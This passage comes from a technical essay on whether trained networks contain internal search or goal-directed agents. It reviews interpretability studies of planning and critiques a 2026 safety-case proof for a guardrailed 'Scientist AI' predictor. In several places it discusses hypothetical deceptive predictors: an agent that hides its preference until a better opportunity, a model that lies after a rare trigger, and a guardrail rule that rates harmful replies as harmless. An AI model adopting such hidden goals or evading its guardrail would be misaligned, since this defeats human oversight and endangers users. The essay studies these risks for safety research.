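The construction approaches this limit very slowly, however. For a program of a million bits, K / log2 K is about 50,000. With the matrix size that Musat chooses, b is 2,518, and storing and reading the program takes about 400,000 non-zero weights, eight times the limiting number. Reading the program alone takes 6.3 million passes. Even for a program of a trillion bits, the construction uses more than twice the limiting number of weights. A better choice of b would help, but the formula is a poor guide to how many weights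 a program as short as S would need.

Musat's paper is a preprint. He says he used AI tools to help construct the proofs and write the appendices, and that he checked every construction the tools proposed.

### The same penalty with and without a loop

Together, the two papers suggest that a penalty on weights acts roughly like a circuit-size prior in a network without loops and like a description-length prior in a looped one. This is an inference, since neither paper discusses internal optimizers and the two theorems use different norms. A simple count supports it for weights of constant precision. Each non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the penalty, so the penalty limits the number of connections, and a loop can reuse the same connections for every repeated step.

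With 200 types of maze, the rules R have the smaller circuit and the search S has the shorter program. A loop could therefore reverse which of them the same penalty favors, without any change to the data. The penalty for D's extra reasoning would then depend only on the difference in program length, d, which could be negative, instead of on 262,144 gates. So looping may make short, slow optimizers likely again, including ones with an ulterior goal.

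Ordinary transformers fall between the two cases. In a single pass, a transformer applies each layer's weights to every word or word fragment (*token*), so it reuses weights across positions but not from one layer to the next. A chain of thought adds the missing loop. Other researchers have proved that this lets a transformer compute anything a Turing machine can, even with constant-precision weights, if the text can be as long as needed. Musat expects his theorem to hold for most looped designs with this ability.

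How much a single pass can do depends on how many operations it can perform one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this by circuit depth, the longest chain of operations from input to output. A circuit can be enormous and still shallow if most of its operations happen in parallel. For one pass of a transformer with L layers, T tokens and D numbers in each token's internal representation, the depth grows no faster than

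L × (log T + log D)

For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the calculated upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model listed to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the largest model's bound.

If each of S's 2^20 steps took one operation and depended on the result of the one before, the largest model would need at least 90 passes to run S and at least 113 to run D. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that ordinary programs can solve planning in Markov decision processes in polynomial time, but that circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't, under widely believed conjectures. They therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

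Unlike a speed prior, this limit does not penalize extra reasoning that fits into the layers, which takes no extra time because all the layers run anyway. Carlsmith guessed that a schemer would need at least ten additional steps in sequence. Ten operations are less than 0.1% of the bound for the largest Gemma 3 model, so a schemer that needed about that many would be penalized only for the weights it used.

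A prior can limit a program's running time without penalizing the steps it takes within that limit. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses a modified program prior that gives equal weight to all programs of a fixed number of bits, including padding, but stops each one after t steps. If t is 1.2 million, S finishes and D doesn't. If t is 2 million, both finish, and their relative weights depend only on their lengths before padding, as under the universal prior.

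Adding passes quickly raises the limit on serial depth. DiffusionGemma is a language model that revises a block of text over repeated passes instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 on its serial depth, which is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model. These bounds count only operations between readable intermediate results, so if people can read what DiffusionGemma passes from one revision to the next, its bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's.

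An optimizer that runs through a readable chain of thought may need few weights, but it has to write out some of its search in words. A recurrent network, which feeds its internal activations back into itself, could run the same search without writing any of it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding recurrent designs for this reason.

### The smallest network and the network that training finds

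Both theorems describe the lowest possible weight norm, and training may end far above it. Finding the smallest looped network would reveal, at least approximately, the length of the shortest program, which no procedure can compute in general. The smallest circuit is easier to find in principle, since one could try every circuit in order of size, but no known algorithm does much better than that. Jacot hopes that the approximate convexity will eventually help to show that gradient descent finds small circuits by learning their parts separately. He has not proved this, and he describes his early results only as promising.

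Musat's stored programs may be particularly hard to reach by gradient descent because they depend on exactly which entries of a matrix are non-zero, and changing one entry could make a working program useless. A trained network could still hold a short algorithm in some other form, but the theorem doesn't show that training would lead to it.

Even the exact minimum of error plus weight penalty may be too coarse a guide to decide between S and D. Musat compares the network at this minimum with the best explanation under a prior that gives f a weight proportional to 2^(−K(f)). The total code length of each is the length of its program plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the data. If the penalty has the right strength, the ratio of the two totals approaches 1, but the functions can still differ. A 1% difference in a million-bit total is 10,000 bits, and a difference of ten bits is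 enough to give either S or D nearly all the weight.

The right penalty strength also depends on the task, because it has to grow with the logarithm of the total code length. A billion-bit problem needs a penalty about one and a half times as strong as a million-bit one. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) instead designs transformer training objectives that measure description length more directly, and proves that their minimum compresses the data nearly as well as possible when the available resources are large enough.

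#### Why equal complexities don't give equal priors

The agentic share depends on the weight of every predictor in the low-loss set, so calculating it requires a complete prior. Giving each function f a weight of β^(−N(f)), where N(f) is the smallest norm in Musat's theorem and β is a constant, does not produce one, because the weights sum to infinity however large β is. This happens because N(f) grows more slowly than K(f). Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of about K bits, and each would get a weight of about β^(−K / log2 K) (taking δ as 1), so the number of functions eventually grows faster than their weights shrink.

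The other obvious choice is to draw the weights from a distribution that favours small values. Musat's Proposition 14 covers the case where every weight is drawn independently from the same distribution and the network becomes very large. Let μ be the expected number of non-zero weights.

1. If μ grows without limit, the probability that the norm is below any fixed value goes to zero.
2. If μ approaches a finite number, the probability that the network ever outputs anything goes to zero.

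In the first case, the number of non-zero weights is rarely less than half its expected value, and each non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the norm. For example, if a million weights each have an even chance of being non-zero, the probability that 250,000 or fewer are non-zero is below one in 100,000.

In the second case, the network can output a symbol or stop only if some internal number has both a non-zero weight leading into it and a non-zero weight connecting it to the output. If a few non-zero weights are scattered over a huge network, two of them rarely connect in this way. With d weights in total, of which we expect μ to be non-zero, the probability that the network ever outputs a symbol or stops is at most about 2μ²/d. For a million weights of which we expect ten to be non-zero, that is 0.02%, so at least about 99.98% of these networks do neither.

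The universal prior, by contrast, gives every short, working program a definite share of the probability. A network's smallest norm can therefore match program length even though random networks almost never have a small norm, or almost never work. Proposition 14 doesn't rule out that large random networks favour short programs for another reason, such as spare weights that act like padding, and Musat leaves this open for the first case.

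Bushnaq approaches the same question from the learner's side. He considers a network whose weights have a uniform prior over a finite box, and he updates that prior on the data by Bayes' rule. For any particular setting w of the weights, the learner's total loss after N examples is at most

(loss of w) + C(w, ε) + N × ε

where C(w, ε) is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box that gives nearly the same predictions as w. The tolerance ε sets how close those predictions must be on every possible input. If one setting in 2^100 is close enough, C(w, ε) is 100 bits. It plays the part that program length plays in the guarantee for the universal prior.

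The two priors would be nearly interchangeable if programs and networks could each imitate the other using a fixed number of extra bits, as two programming languages can. Bushnaq guesses that programs can imitate networks in this way, given enough time and memory. He thinks the reverse is probably false for networks in general. For example, a family of polynomials with adjustable coefficients fits his definition of a network, and he doubts that a uniform prior over those coefficients behaves much like a uniform prior over programs. He had expected a proof of the reverse for transformers with a chain of thought, since they can simulate a computer with limited time and memory, but found it harder than he thought. Even with a proof, the number of extra bits could exceed the few bits that separate S from D, so it would matter as much as the choice of machine does under the universal prior.

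## Internal search found in trained networks

Theorems about the smallest possible network don't show what training produces. Researchers have looked for search and planning inside some trained networks and found something like them in a few.

Most of this work studies a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as a future move, from the activations. A network may encode such a fact without using it, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes this distinction for language models writing rhymes. In the paper's terms, part of a model holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme much better there than elsewhere. That part is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activations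 with those from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme.

### Optimization within the input

Some early claims are about how transformers learn from examples in their input. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that they run gradient descent within a single forward pass. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to transformers trained on next-token prediction and borrows the term "mesa-optimization" for this process.

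A small example shows what such an optimizer does. Suppose the input lists pairs (x, y) from an unknown rule y = wx, and the network has to predict y for a new x. Start with w = 0 and take one gradient step of size η on half the squared error. The result is

w = η × Σ x_i y_i

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, this gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, which fits both pairs exactly. The prediction for a new x is then η × Σ y_i (x_i × x). A linear attention layer can compute this directly by weighting each earlier y_i by the product of its x_i and the new x.

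One step of gradient descent is closer to a stored formula than to search, because the network never compares candidates. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training produces a network that takes one such step under a certain condition on the data, but that in general the trained network doesn't run ordinary gradient descent on this problem. The networks learned to predict, and their inner objective is only to fit the examples in the input, not to achieve a goal about the world.

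### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the explicit search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that takes in a board and gives each legal move a probability. It was trained to predict the results of searches that an earlier model had run, rather than to win. Because the training data came from a search, a compressed search is a natural way to fit them.

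Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles, from a set of 900,000, that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Each had a best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

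Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they tested only one line of play. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies a lot with the position. That is closer to search, but it remains to be shown that the network scores the lines against each other and picks the best.

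Look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the tests on 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead still worked, but the late layers shifted the output toward safer moves. Steering the activations against this shift recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. The training targets didn't favour these mistakes either, since the search used in training would have put an average of 93.1% of the target on the correct move. Leela therefore combines look-ahead with learned habits that can override it, so it's hard to classify simply as an internal optimizer or not. None of these studies shows a goal beyond choosing good chess moves.

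### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a recurrent network for such games, called DRC. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs them three times before each move, while keeping a memory of earlier moves. It learns by reinforcement from the game's rewards, so its training objective is to win. The network isn't given the rules or a planning procedure.

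Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict where the agent would go and which way it would push boxes from each square's activations. The predictions formed connected paths that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. To check that the agent used these paths, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Editing the represented plan made the agent solve the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when they edited its own path and 56% to 81% when they edited a box's path, depending on the layer. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases on average.

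Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also found a plan that affected the agent's moves. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They couldn't find where the network stored a value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same trained network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They read the plan directly from grids of activations, each with one number per square. A high number in a "right" grid means a box on that square will be pushed right. Fixed patterns of weights extend these paths one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it, a form of backtracking. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses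 the weaker.

Erasing the memory in the 59 grids that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 grids. Erasing a random 37 of the path grids lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of grids erased explains only part of the difference.

This fits most of the usual meaning of search, since the network builds competing paths, scores them roughly by activation strength and selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues call it an agentic mesa-optimizer and point out that its internal values differ from the training reward. The reward penalizes every move by 0.1, but the activations don't measure a path's length. The network usually picks short paths because they connect first. In one test, the researchers gave it two partly built paths, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one.

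The network selects moves for their effects on boxes, so if the board counts as the world, the network has something like a goal about the world. But its training rewarded exactly those effects, so the result doesn't show that a network trained only to predict would acquire such a goal. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the network's goal extends beyond the current level.

#### Extra time to plan

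Sokoban also gives some evidence about whether limits on running time suppress search. The network has only nine layers of sequential computation for each move. In the 2024 experiments, letting it process the first board six more times before moving added 54 layers of computation and raised the success rate by 4.7%. The benefit shrank slightly after 16 extra passes.

The agent also gained this time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level. Its plan improved faster during these detours than at other times. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early detours. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the detours with waiting.

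A detour that wastes two moves lowers the reward by 0.2, while finishing a level adds 10. Ignoring other rewards and any discount for delay, using two moves for extra thinking raises expected reward if it increases the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points. A linear time penalty therefore didn't remove planning here, because planning added more reward than the penalty took away.

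Planning doesn't require a loop, either. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of it in a Sokoban agent with an ordinary feedforward network, and Leela looks ahead in a single pass. These cases suggest that a tight limit on sequential steps doesn't rule out all planning. They don't show how far ahead a network can plan within such a limit, or how often it would plan on tasks where planning helps less.

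### Planned words in language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, although developers usually train them further to follow instructions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about grabbing a carrot, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and changing that representation changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

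Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same thing in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that fit it (backward planning). They argue that reading a future word from the activations isn't enough, because a probe could predict the future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

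In the simplest test, the model predicts the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct word is "an" because "accountant" is coming. Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always predicted "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made models that had succeeded do worse on "an" cases. Multiplying those features by five greatly helped models that had failed. Neither change had much effect on "a" cases, where the more common word was already right.

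Couplets gave a weaker result. Given 985 opening lines, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it early, but rarely adjusted the words before it to fit. The result from Haiku therefore carried over only in part. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive findings from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding the average difference between two sets of activations changed both the planned word and the words before it. The two studies may be compatible, because steering shows that a model can respond to an inserted plan, but the model might still make little use of such plans on its own. Hanna and Ameisen also got more planning in ordinary prose when they steered the models towards particular words.

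Planning a word falls somewhere between recalling a stored association and running a search. The model works backward from a target, but these experiments don't show it scoring several candidate lines and choosing the best. The target is also a word in the model's own text, and none of the experiments showed a model picking a word for its effect on a reader.

### Why the positive cases don't give a share

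These studies identify some agentic predictors but don't measure what share of all predictors is agentic. Researchers choose tasks where search is likely to help, because they expect to find it there. Taufeeque and colleagues chose Sokoban partly because earlier work agreed that this architecture plans in that game. Jenner and colleagues kept only the 2.5% of their puzzles most likely to need look-ahead. That was sensible for finding the mechanism, but they tested all 22,500 positions on the same network, so their sample includes only one network.

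If search wins on one task in a hundred and simple rules win on the rest, a researcher who studies only puzzle games will report the same positive cases as if search won on nearly every task. The studies refute the claim that gradient descent never produces search, but not Vendrov's weaker claim that it doesn't generally select for search.

Detecting search is also uncertain. The 2024 and 2025 studies reached different conclusions about search in the same Sokoban network. The first looked for a separate estimate of each plan's value, while the second found something like a value in the activations that represented the plan. A network could also search in a form that nobody has thought to test for.

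Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to a count in 2025, when they examined four more networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds. All four had the grids for paths and the weights that extend them, though the competition between paths was clear in most of the networks but not all. If we treat the five networks as a random sample and count all of them as planners, the share of planners among such networks is at least 55% with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55). This bound applies to one architecture and one training method on one game, and the networks didn't have to reach the same loss.

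### A study that could estimate a share

A better study would use a task that both rules and search can solve, and vary how much search helps. Mazes would work well, with the number of maze types as one variable. Researchers would train many small networks from different seeds, varying depth, weight decay and whether the network can loop. They would save each network when its training loss first fell below a fixed bound, and separately count those that never reached it. The saved networks would be samples from the low-loss set as training reaches it, so the study would measure the share of networks that search under the distribution of trained networks, not under a theoretical prior.

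The theorems on weight norm suggest a pattern to look for. Using the invented sizes of the rules R and the search S, a penalty on weights should favour these programs:

| Types of maze | Network without a loop | Looped network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Rules | Rules |
| 1,000 | Rules | Search |
| 200,000 | Search | Search |

The boundaries would be different for real networks. The useful prediction is in the middle row, where adding a loop changes the winner. If weight decay is responsible, the loop's effect should grow with stronger decay and fade without it. Varying the depth of networks without loops would test time limits separately. If deeper networks searched more often on the same mazes at the same loss, a shortage of sequential steps was probably limiting search in the shallower ones.

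Each network would need a score for how much it searches. Testing it on new kinds of maze would be an easy first step, since a network that follows a wall should fail on mazes with loops, while one that searches for a path should still solve them. Researchers would then look inside the network for representations of competing paths, disable whatever seems to compare them, and measure how many mazes the network can still solve. A score between 0 and 1 would suit networks like Leela, which combine look-ahead with heuristics.

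The detector itself needs testing on networks whose methods are known. Some could learn to imitate a search step by step and others to imitate wall-following rules, and the people running the detector wouldn't know which was which. Suppose it flags a fraction s of the networks that search and a fraction f of those that don't. If it flags a fraction q of the networks in the main study, the corrected share is

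(q − f) / (s − f)

For example, if s is 60%, f is 5% and q is 20%, the corrected share is about 27%. This correction works only if the detector catches search in the main study about as often as it catches planted search.

If about half of trained networks search, estimating that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 networks. Testing three numbers of maze types, three depths and three strengths of weight decay, each with and without a loop, makes 54 combinations, or about 20,800 networks. That is feasible if the networks are small, since Mingard and colleagues trained one network a million times. But if none of the 385 networks in a combination searched, the true share could still be as high as 0.8%. Ruling out a share of one in a million would take about three million networks, even with a perfect detector.

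All of this would estimate the share of internal optimizers. Finding agentic predictors would take a further test in which outputs have consequences. For example, some mazes could have two equally good routes, and the network's choice could determine which maze comes next. A predictor that only searches for a route has no reason to choose one because of the maze that follows, while an agent might consistently choose the route that leads to mazes it prefers. An agent like D could hide this preference while it waits for a better opportunity, so researchers would also have to find the objective inside the network and change it. They could then see whether the routes changed too, even on mazes where the original objective and the training task agreed.

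## A 2026 proof that dangerous predictors are rare

A paper published in July 2026 offers a proof meant to bound something close to the agentic share without measuring it. The proof concerns Scientist AI, a system proposed by researchers associated with LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design. Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions without having goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the paper as a formal safety case.

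*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had earlier argued for the same system on the grounds that the extra bits in an agentic theory lower its prior weight. It also argued that such a theory should predict worse, partly because computation is limited. A neural network has to compute what each theory implies for the data. If it must also compute a long-term plan for a takeover, it has less computation left for its predictions.

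The paper offers this as a reply to Christiano's malign-prior argument and says the threat needs more research. The reply works best against goals that someone would have to write into the theory. It works less well against goals that evolve inside a simulated universe, where the only penalty is for the computation required.

Both penalties apply to theories about the world, but an agent could also arise in the network that evaluates those theories. A prior over theories doesn't assign probabilities to that network's weights. Bengio and colleagues therefore use two distributions in the 2026 paper. A prior over causal models, perhaps one that favours short descriptions, defines the answers the network should learn to give. They use the initialization distribution to measure how common dangerous networks are.

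### The predictor and its guardrail

The predictor Q takes a question and some context and outputs a probability. Its target is a Bayesian posterior P, obtained by updating the prior over causal models on a fixed set of observations. The training loss is zero only if Q matches P on every question in a large fixed family. Training must not reward or select a predictor for the effects its answers would have.

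This loss covers more than the error on a set of training examples. An agent that gave false answers only after a rare signal would have a positive loss, because some questions in the family contain the signal. But the loss could be tiny. For example, if questions about harm have 1% of the weight in training, the agent lies on one in 10,000 of them, and each lie adds 5 units of loss, the total loss rises by only 0.000005.

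Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses Q to estimate the probability of a harmful event H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer raises the estimated log-odds of H by at least a set amount, the guardrail withholds it. A predictor can pass this check by underestimating harm.

Bengio and colleagues call Q *dangerous* if its guarded answers, over the whole deployment, would raise the log-odds of H under P by more than a chosen limit. For example, a limit of ln 2 lets the odds double, so if H had a probability of 1% with every answer withheld, the answers could raise it to just under 2%.

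A predictor with no goals is dangerous by this definition if it consistently misses the warning signs of H. An agent whose goal has no bearing on H isn't dangerous, so a bound on dangerous predictors limits only the agents that would cause the chosen harm.

### Loss bands and the bound

The proof sorts predictors by their training loss into bands of equal width. Let μ be the initialization distribution, B a band and D the set of dangerous predictors. The first quantity in the bound is

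R_shell = the largest value of μ(D ∩ B) / μ(B) over all bands B

This is the formula for the agentic share, with dangerous predictors replacing agentic ones and a loss band replacing the low-loss set. It takes the largest value across all levels of loss, so it measures the worst case.

The second quantity, C_bad, limits how much training can raise the dangerous share within a band. At every training step and in every band, the dangerous share among trained networks must be at most C_bad times the share under μ. Theorem 5.26 then says that at any training step

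probability that the network is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof takes three steps:

1. The probability of a dangerous network is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that training is in that band times the dangerous share there.
2. By the definitions of C_bad and R_shell, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell.
3. The probabilities of being in the various bands add up to 1, so the whole sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

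Suppose there are three bands, in which the share of dangerous networks under μ is one, two and three in a million, and training can multiply each share by at most 100. The probability of a dangerous network is then at most 300 in a million, or 0.03%, however training shifts probability between the bands.

Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants the limit on enrichment. They also say that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is a million or more, the bound is at least 1, which puts no limit on a probability. The case for safety therefore depends on the argument that both numbers are small.

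The paper gives a simpler fallback argument that uses neither number. With enough computation Q approaches P, so the system becomes safe if P's guarded answers are safe. The theorem is meant to cover the earlier part of training, which might produce a dangerous network before Q gets close to P.

### Ten thousand errors or one rule

To show why R_shell should be small, the paper imagines a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to users who were healthy at the start, brought about by gradual influence over many conversations. Suppose this requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users, and that 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is

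0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The paper calls this a heuristic, says that the 1% is only illustrative, and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

The arithmetic is right, but a network doesn't produce its 10,000 answers independently. It computes them all with the same weights, so one internal rule could cause every error. Suppose the rule amounts to "rate this chatbot's replies as harmless" and takes 300 bits to specify. Under a description-length measure, a predictor with the rule has about

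2^−300 ≈ 10^−90

times the weight of an otherwise identical predictor without it. This is an analysis of the illustration, not a counterexample to the theorem, and the 300 bits are invented. But the two calculations respond very differently to the number of errors:

| Errors needed | Independent errors | One 300-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−20 | 10^−90 |
| 45 | 10^−90 | 10^−90 |
| 10,000 | 10^−20,000 | 10^−90 |
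| 1,000,000 | 10^−2,000,000 | 10^−90 |

A harm that affects more users looks less likely if errors are independent, but not if they come from a shared rule. The paper counts Q's lack of any record of earlier questions as a further obstacle to strategic behaviour, but a rule stored in the weights doesn't need memory because it is present for every question.

Even if training multiplied a share of 10^−90 by 10^60, the probability of a dangerous network would still be only 10^−30. But the rule might need far fewer than 300 bits, because a good predictor already has to model deception and estimate harm, and a dangerous one could reuse that machinery. At 30 bits the share would be about one in a billion, and at 10 bits about one in 1,000. If an agent's goal saved more bits than its extra machinery added, as Hubinger argues can happen, the dangerous predictor would outweigh the otherwise identical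 honest one. So this estimate depends on d, the difference in length between the agent D and the search program S, and the sign of d is still in dispute.

The actual share could be smaller, because the initialization distribution isn't a description-length measure. In a network without a loop, every gate of the rule might need its own weights. If the rule fixed 10,000 bits of the weights, its share would be about 10^−3,010. That is far below 10^−90 but still far above 10^−20,000, the share for 10,000 independent errors. The shared rule is more likely than those errors as long as it fixes fewer than about 66,400 bits.

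### Whether coordinated errors stay rare

Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that a network might contain an internal optimizer. They reply that causing H requires a structured pattern of errors, whether the errors come from an optimizer or from ordinary inaccuracy, and they argue that such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss.

R_shell counts dangerous predictors of every kind, so the theorem holds for shared causes too. But this doesn't show that R_shell is small. The argument that it is small relies on how few patterns of answers would cause H, and a pattern that is rare among possible answers can still be common among networks. For example, correct addition is very rare among the functions that fit a set of training sums, but trained networks learn it.

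Appendix B of the paper turns the argument into a bound on the dangerous share in a single band:

exp(K_train + K_init + log N − d_B × Ψ)

- d_B × Ψ measures how rare a harmful pattern is under a "neutral reference", which stands in for a uniform distribution over the predictors in the band. d_B is roughly the number of possible questions.
- N is the number of different patterns that would cause the harm.
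- K_init allows for the initialization distribution giving dangerous predictors more weight than the neutral reference does.
- K_train allows for training raising their share further.

The appendix calculates Ψ for one special case. It treats the predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question, and assumes that every direction is equally likely. If 10,000 of a million questions matter for the harm, then on average 1% of the squared error falls on them. The probability that at least half of the squared error falls on them is at most about 10^−350,000.

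The proof picks a random direction by drawing an independent random number for each question and then rescaling the whole list. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the only case in which the paper calculates the rarity comes very close to assuming it.

A network's errors might vary in far fewer ways than there are questions, because changing one weight can change thousands of answers. If they varied in only 100 independent ways, one of them harmful, the same formula would give a bound of about 10^−35. A related problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that its exponent can shrink drastically if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which a network can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

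Shared rules could also enter through K_init. If the neutral reference gives a pattern a probability of 10^−20,000 and the initialization distribution gives it 10^−90, then K_init must account for a factor of 10^19,910, which cancels nearly all of the supposed rarity. The paper sets this term to zero in an idealized case and doesn't otherwise estimate it.

Experiments on networks with random weights suggest that the term can be large. In the small networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied, the most common function was about 4 × 10^36 times as probable as it would be if all functions were equally probable. Those experiments didn't look for dangerous functions.

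Bengio and colleagues suggest that the starting weights could even help. If an untrained network gives probabilities near 50%, it is unlikely to make the very low estimates of harm that a dangerous error requires. But the paper's guardrail compares two estimates of harm, one with the answer released and one with it withheld. If both are 50%, there is no difference between them, so the guardrail lets every answer through. The argument would be a good one for a guardrail that blocked every answer with a high estimated probability of harm.

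Such a network isn't scheming, and its own answers may be too useless to cause much harm. If it used the same comparison to screen a chatbot's replies, however, it would approve the harmful ones too. Ignoring whether an answer is released is one simple flaw that disables the guardrail on every question. Training should remove it, because the loss includes questions about the effects of releasing answers. But R_shell takes the worst band, so a flaw common early in training could make R_shell large even if almost no low-loss network has the flaw. The appendix avoids this with a version of the bound that weights each band by the probability that training is in it.

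### What training can favour

The argument that C_bad is small depends on *consequence-invariance*. Roughly, training should treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a reshuffling of future events that leaves both the past and the prior unchanged. Training then does not favor a predictor that brings about one future over a predictor that brings about an equally probable alternative.

The paper's example is a walker who moves left or right along a line, with a published forecast that influences each step. A predictor could use its forecasts to steer the walker to a chosen place. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. If a predictor has the same symmetry and pushes the walker towards +5 on one side, it must push equally hard towards −5 on the other, so it can't steer the walker to +5 from everywhere. Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry doesn't prevent it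 from steering the walker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

The proof requires this symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor it produces, because a partly trained network will make lopsided errors. Under this requirement, training can't reward steering, but it could still produce a network that steers.

An agent like D doesn't need that reward. It gets a low loss by predicting well, just as S does, whatever its reason for doing so. Consequence-invariance removes one important way of producing agents, which is selecting them for their effects on the world, but training could still select an agent for its accuracy.

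The paper argues that training could then favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations. An optimizer can use gradients, remaining errors, the curvature of the loss and its own internal state, but none of these directly identifies dangerous networks. K_train measures how much any of these features could reveal about which networks are dangerous. If 1% of the networks in a band were dangerous, but 20% of those with unusually low curvature were, then e^K_train would be at least 20.

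Some of these correlations might not be accidental. Even without any reward for consequences, weight decay will favour an agent over an honest predictor if the agent's goal takes fewer weights to store, and will work against the agent if it needs more. Nobody has measured which needs more weights for predictors of this kind.

Bengio and colleagues expect K_train to be roughly proportional to the number of independent errors that the harm requires. If the exponent K_train were 10,000 for a harm that requires 10,000 errors, training could multiply the dangerous share by about 10^4,343. The share would remain negligible if it started at 10^−20,000, but not if it started at 10^−90. A single rule that causes every error counts as only one independent error, so training would be expected to multiply the share by less. But this relies on the expected proportionality, which the paper doesn't derive.

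There is little direct evidence about C_bad. Mingard and colleagues found a close match between training and random sampling, which suggests modest enrichment for common functions but provides little evidence about rare ones.

### Testing the two numbers

The paper proposes a test that could refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many networks from independent random weights and record their losses. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors by red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures), focusing on the bands where training spends most of its time. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would be evidence against the claim, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding none wouldn't prove it.

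The test has to distinguish between the two factors. If 50 out of 1,000 trained networks were dangerous, C_bad × R_shell would have to be at least about 5%, allowing for sampling error. But it could be that high either because dangerous networks were common under the initialization distribution or because training had made them common. Measuring R_shell separately would require random networks that already have low loss, and these are extraordinarily rare.

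The paper mentions methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy, with loss in place of energy. It also suggests gradient descent with added noise, which can explore networks at a given loss. These methods could reach low-loss networks that plain random sampling would never find. Researchers would still have to check that the methods sample each band in proportion to μ and don't miss the regions that contain the dangerous networks.

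A second diagnostic in Appendix B targets C_bad. Researchers would choose a harmless property to stand in for danger, compare networks with nearly the same loss, and test whether gradients or curvature predict which ones have that property. If they do, training could be using the same information to make networks with that property more common.

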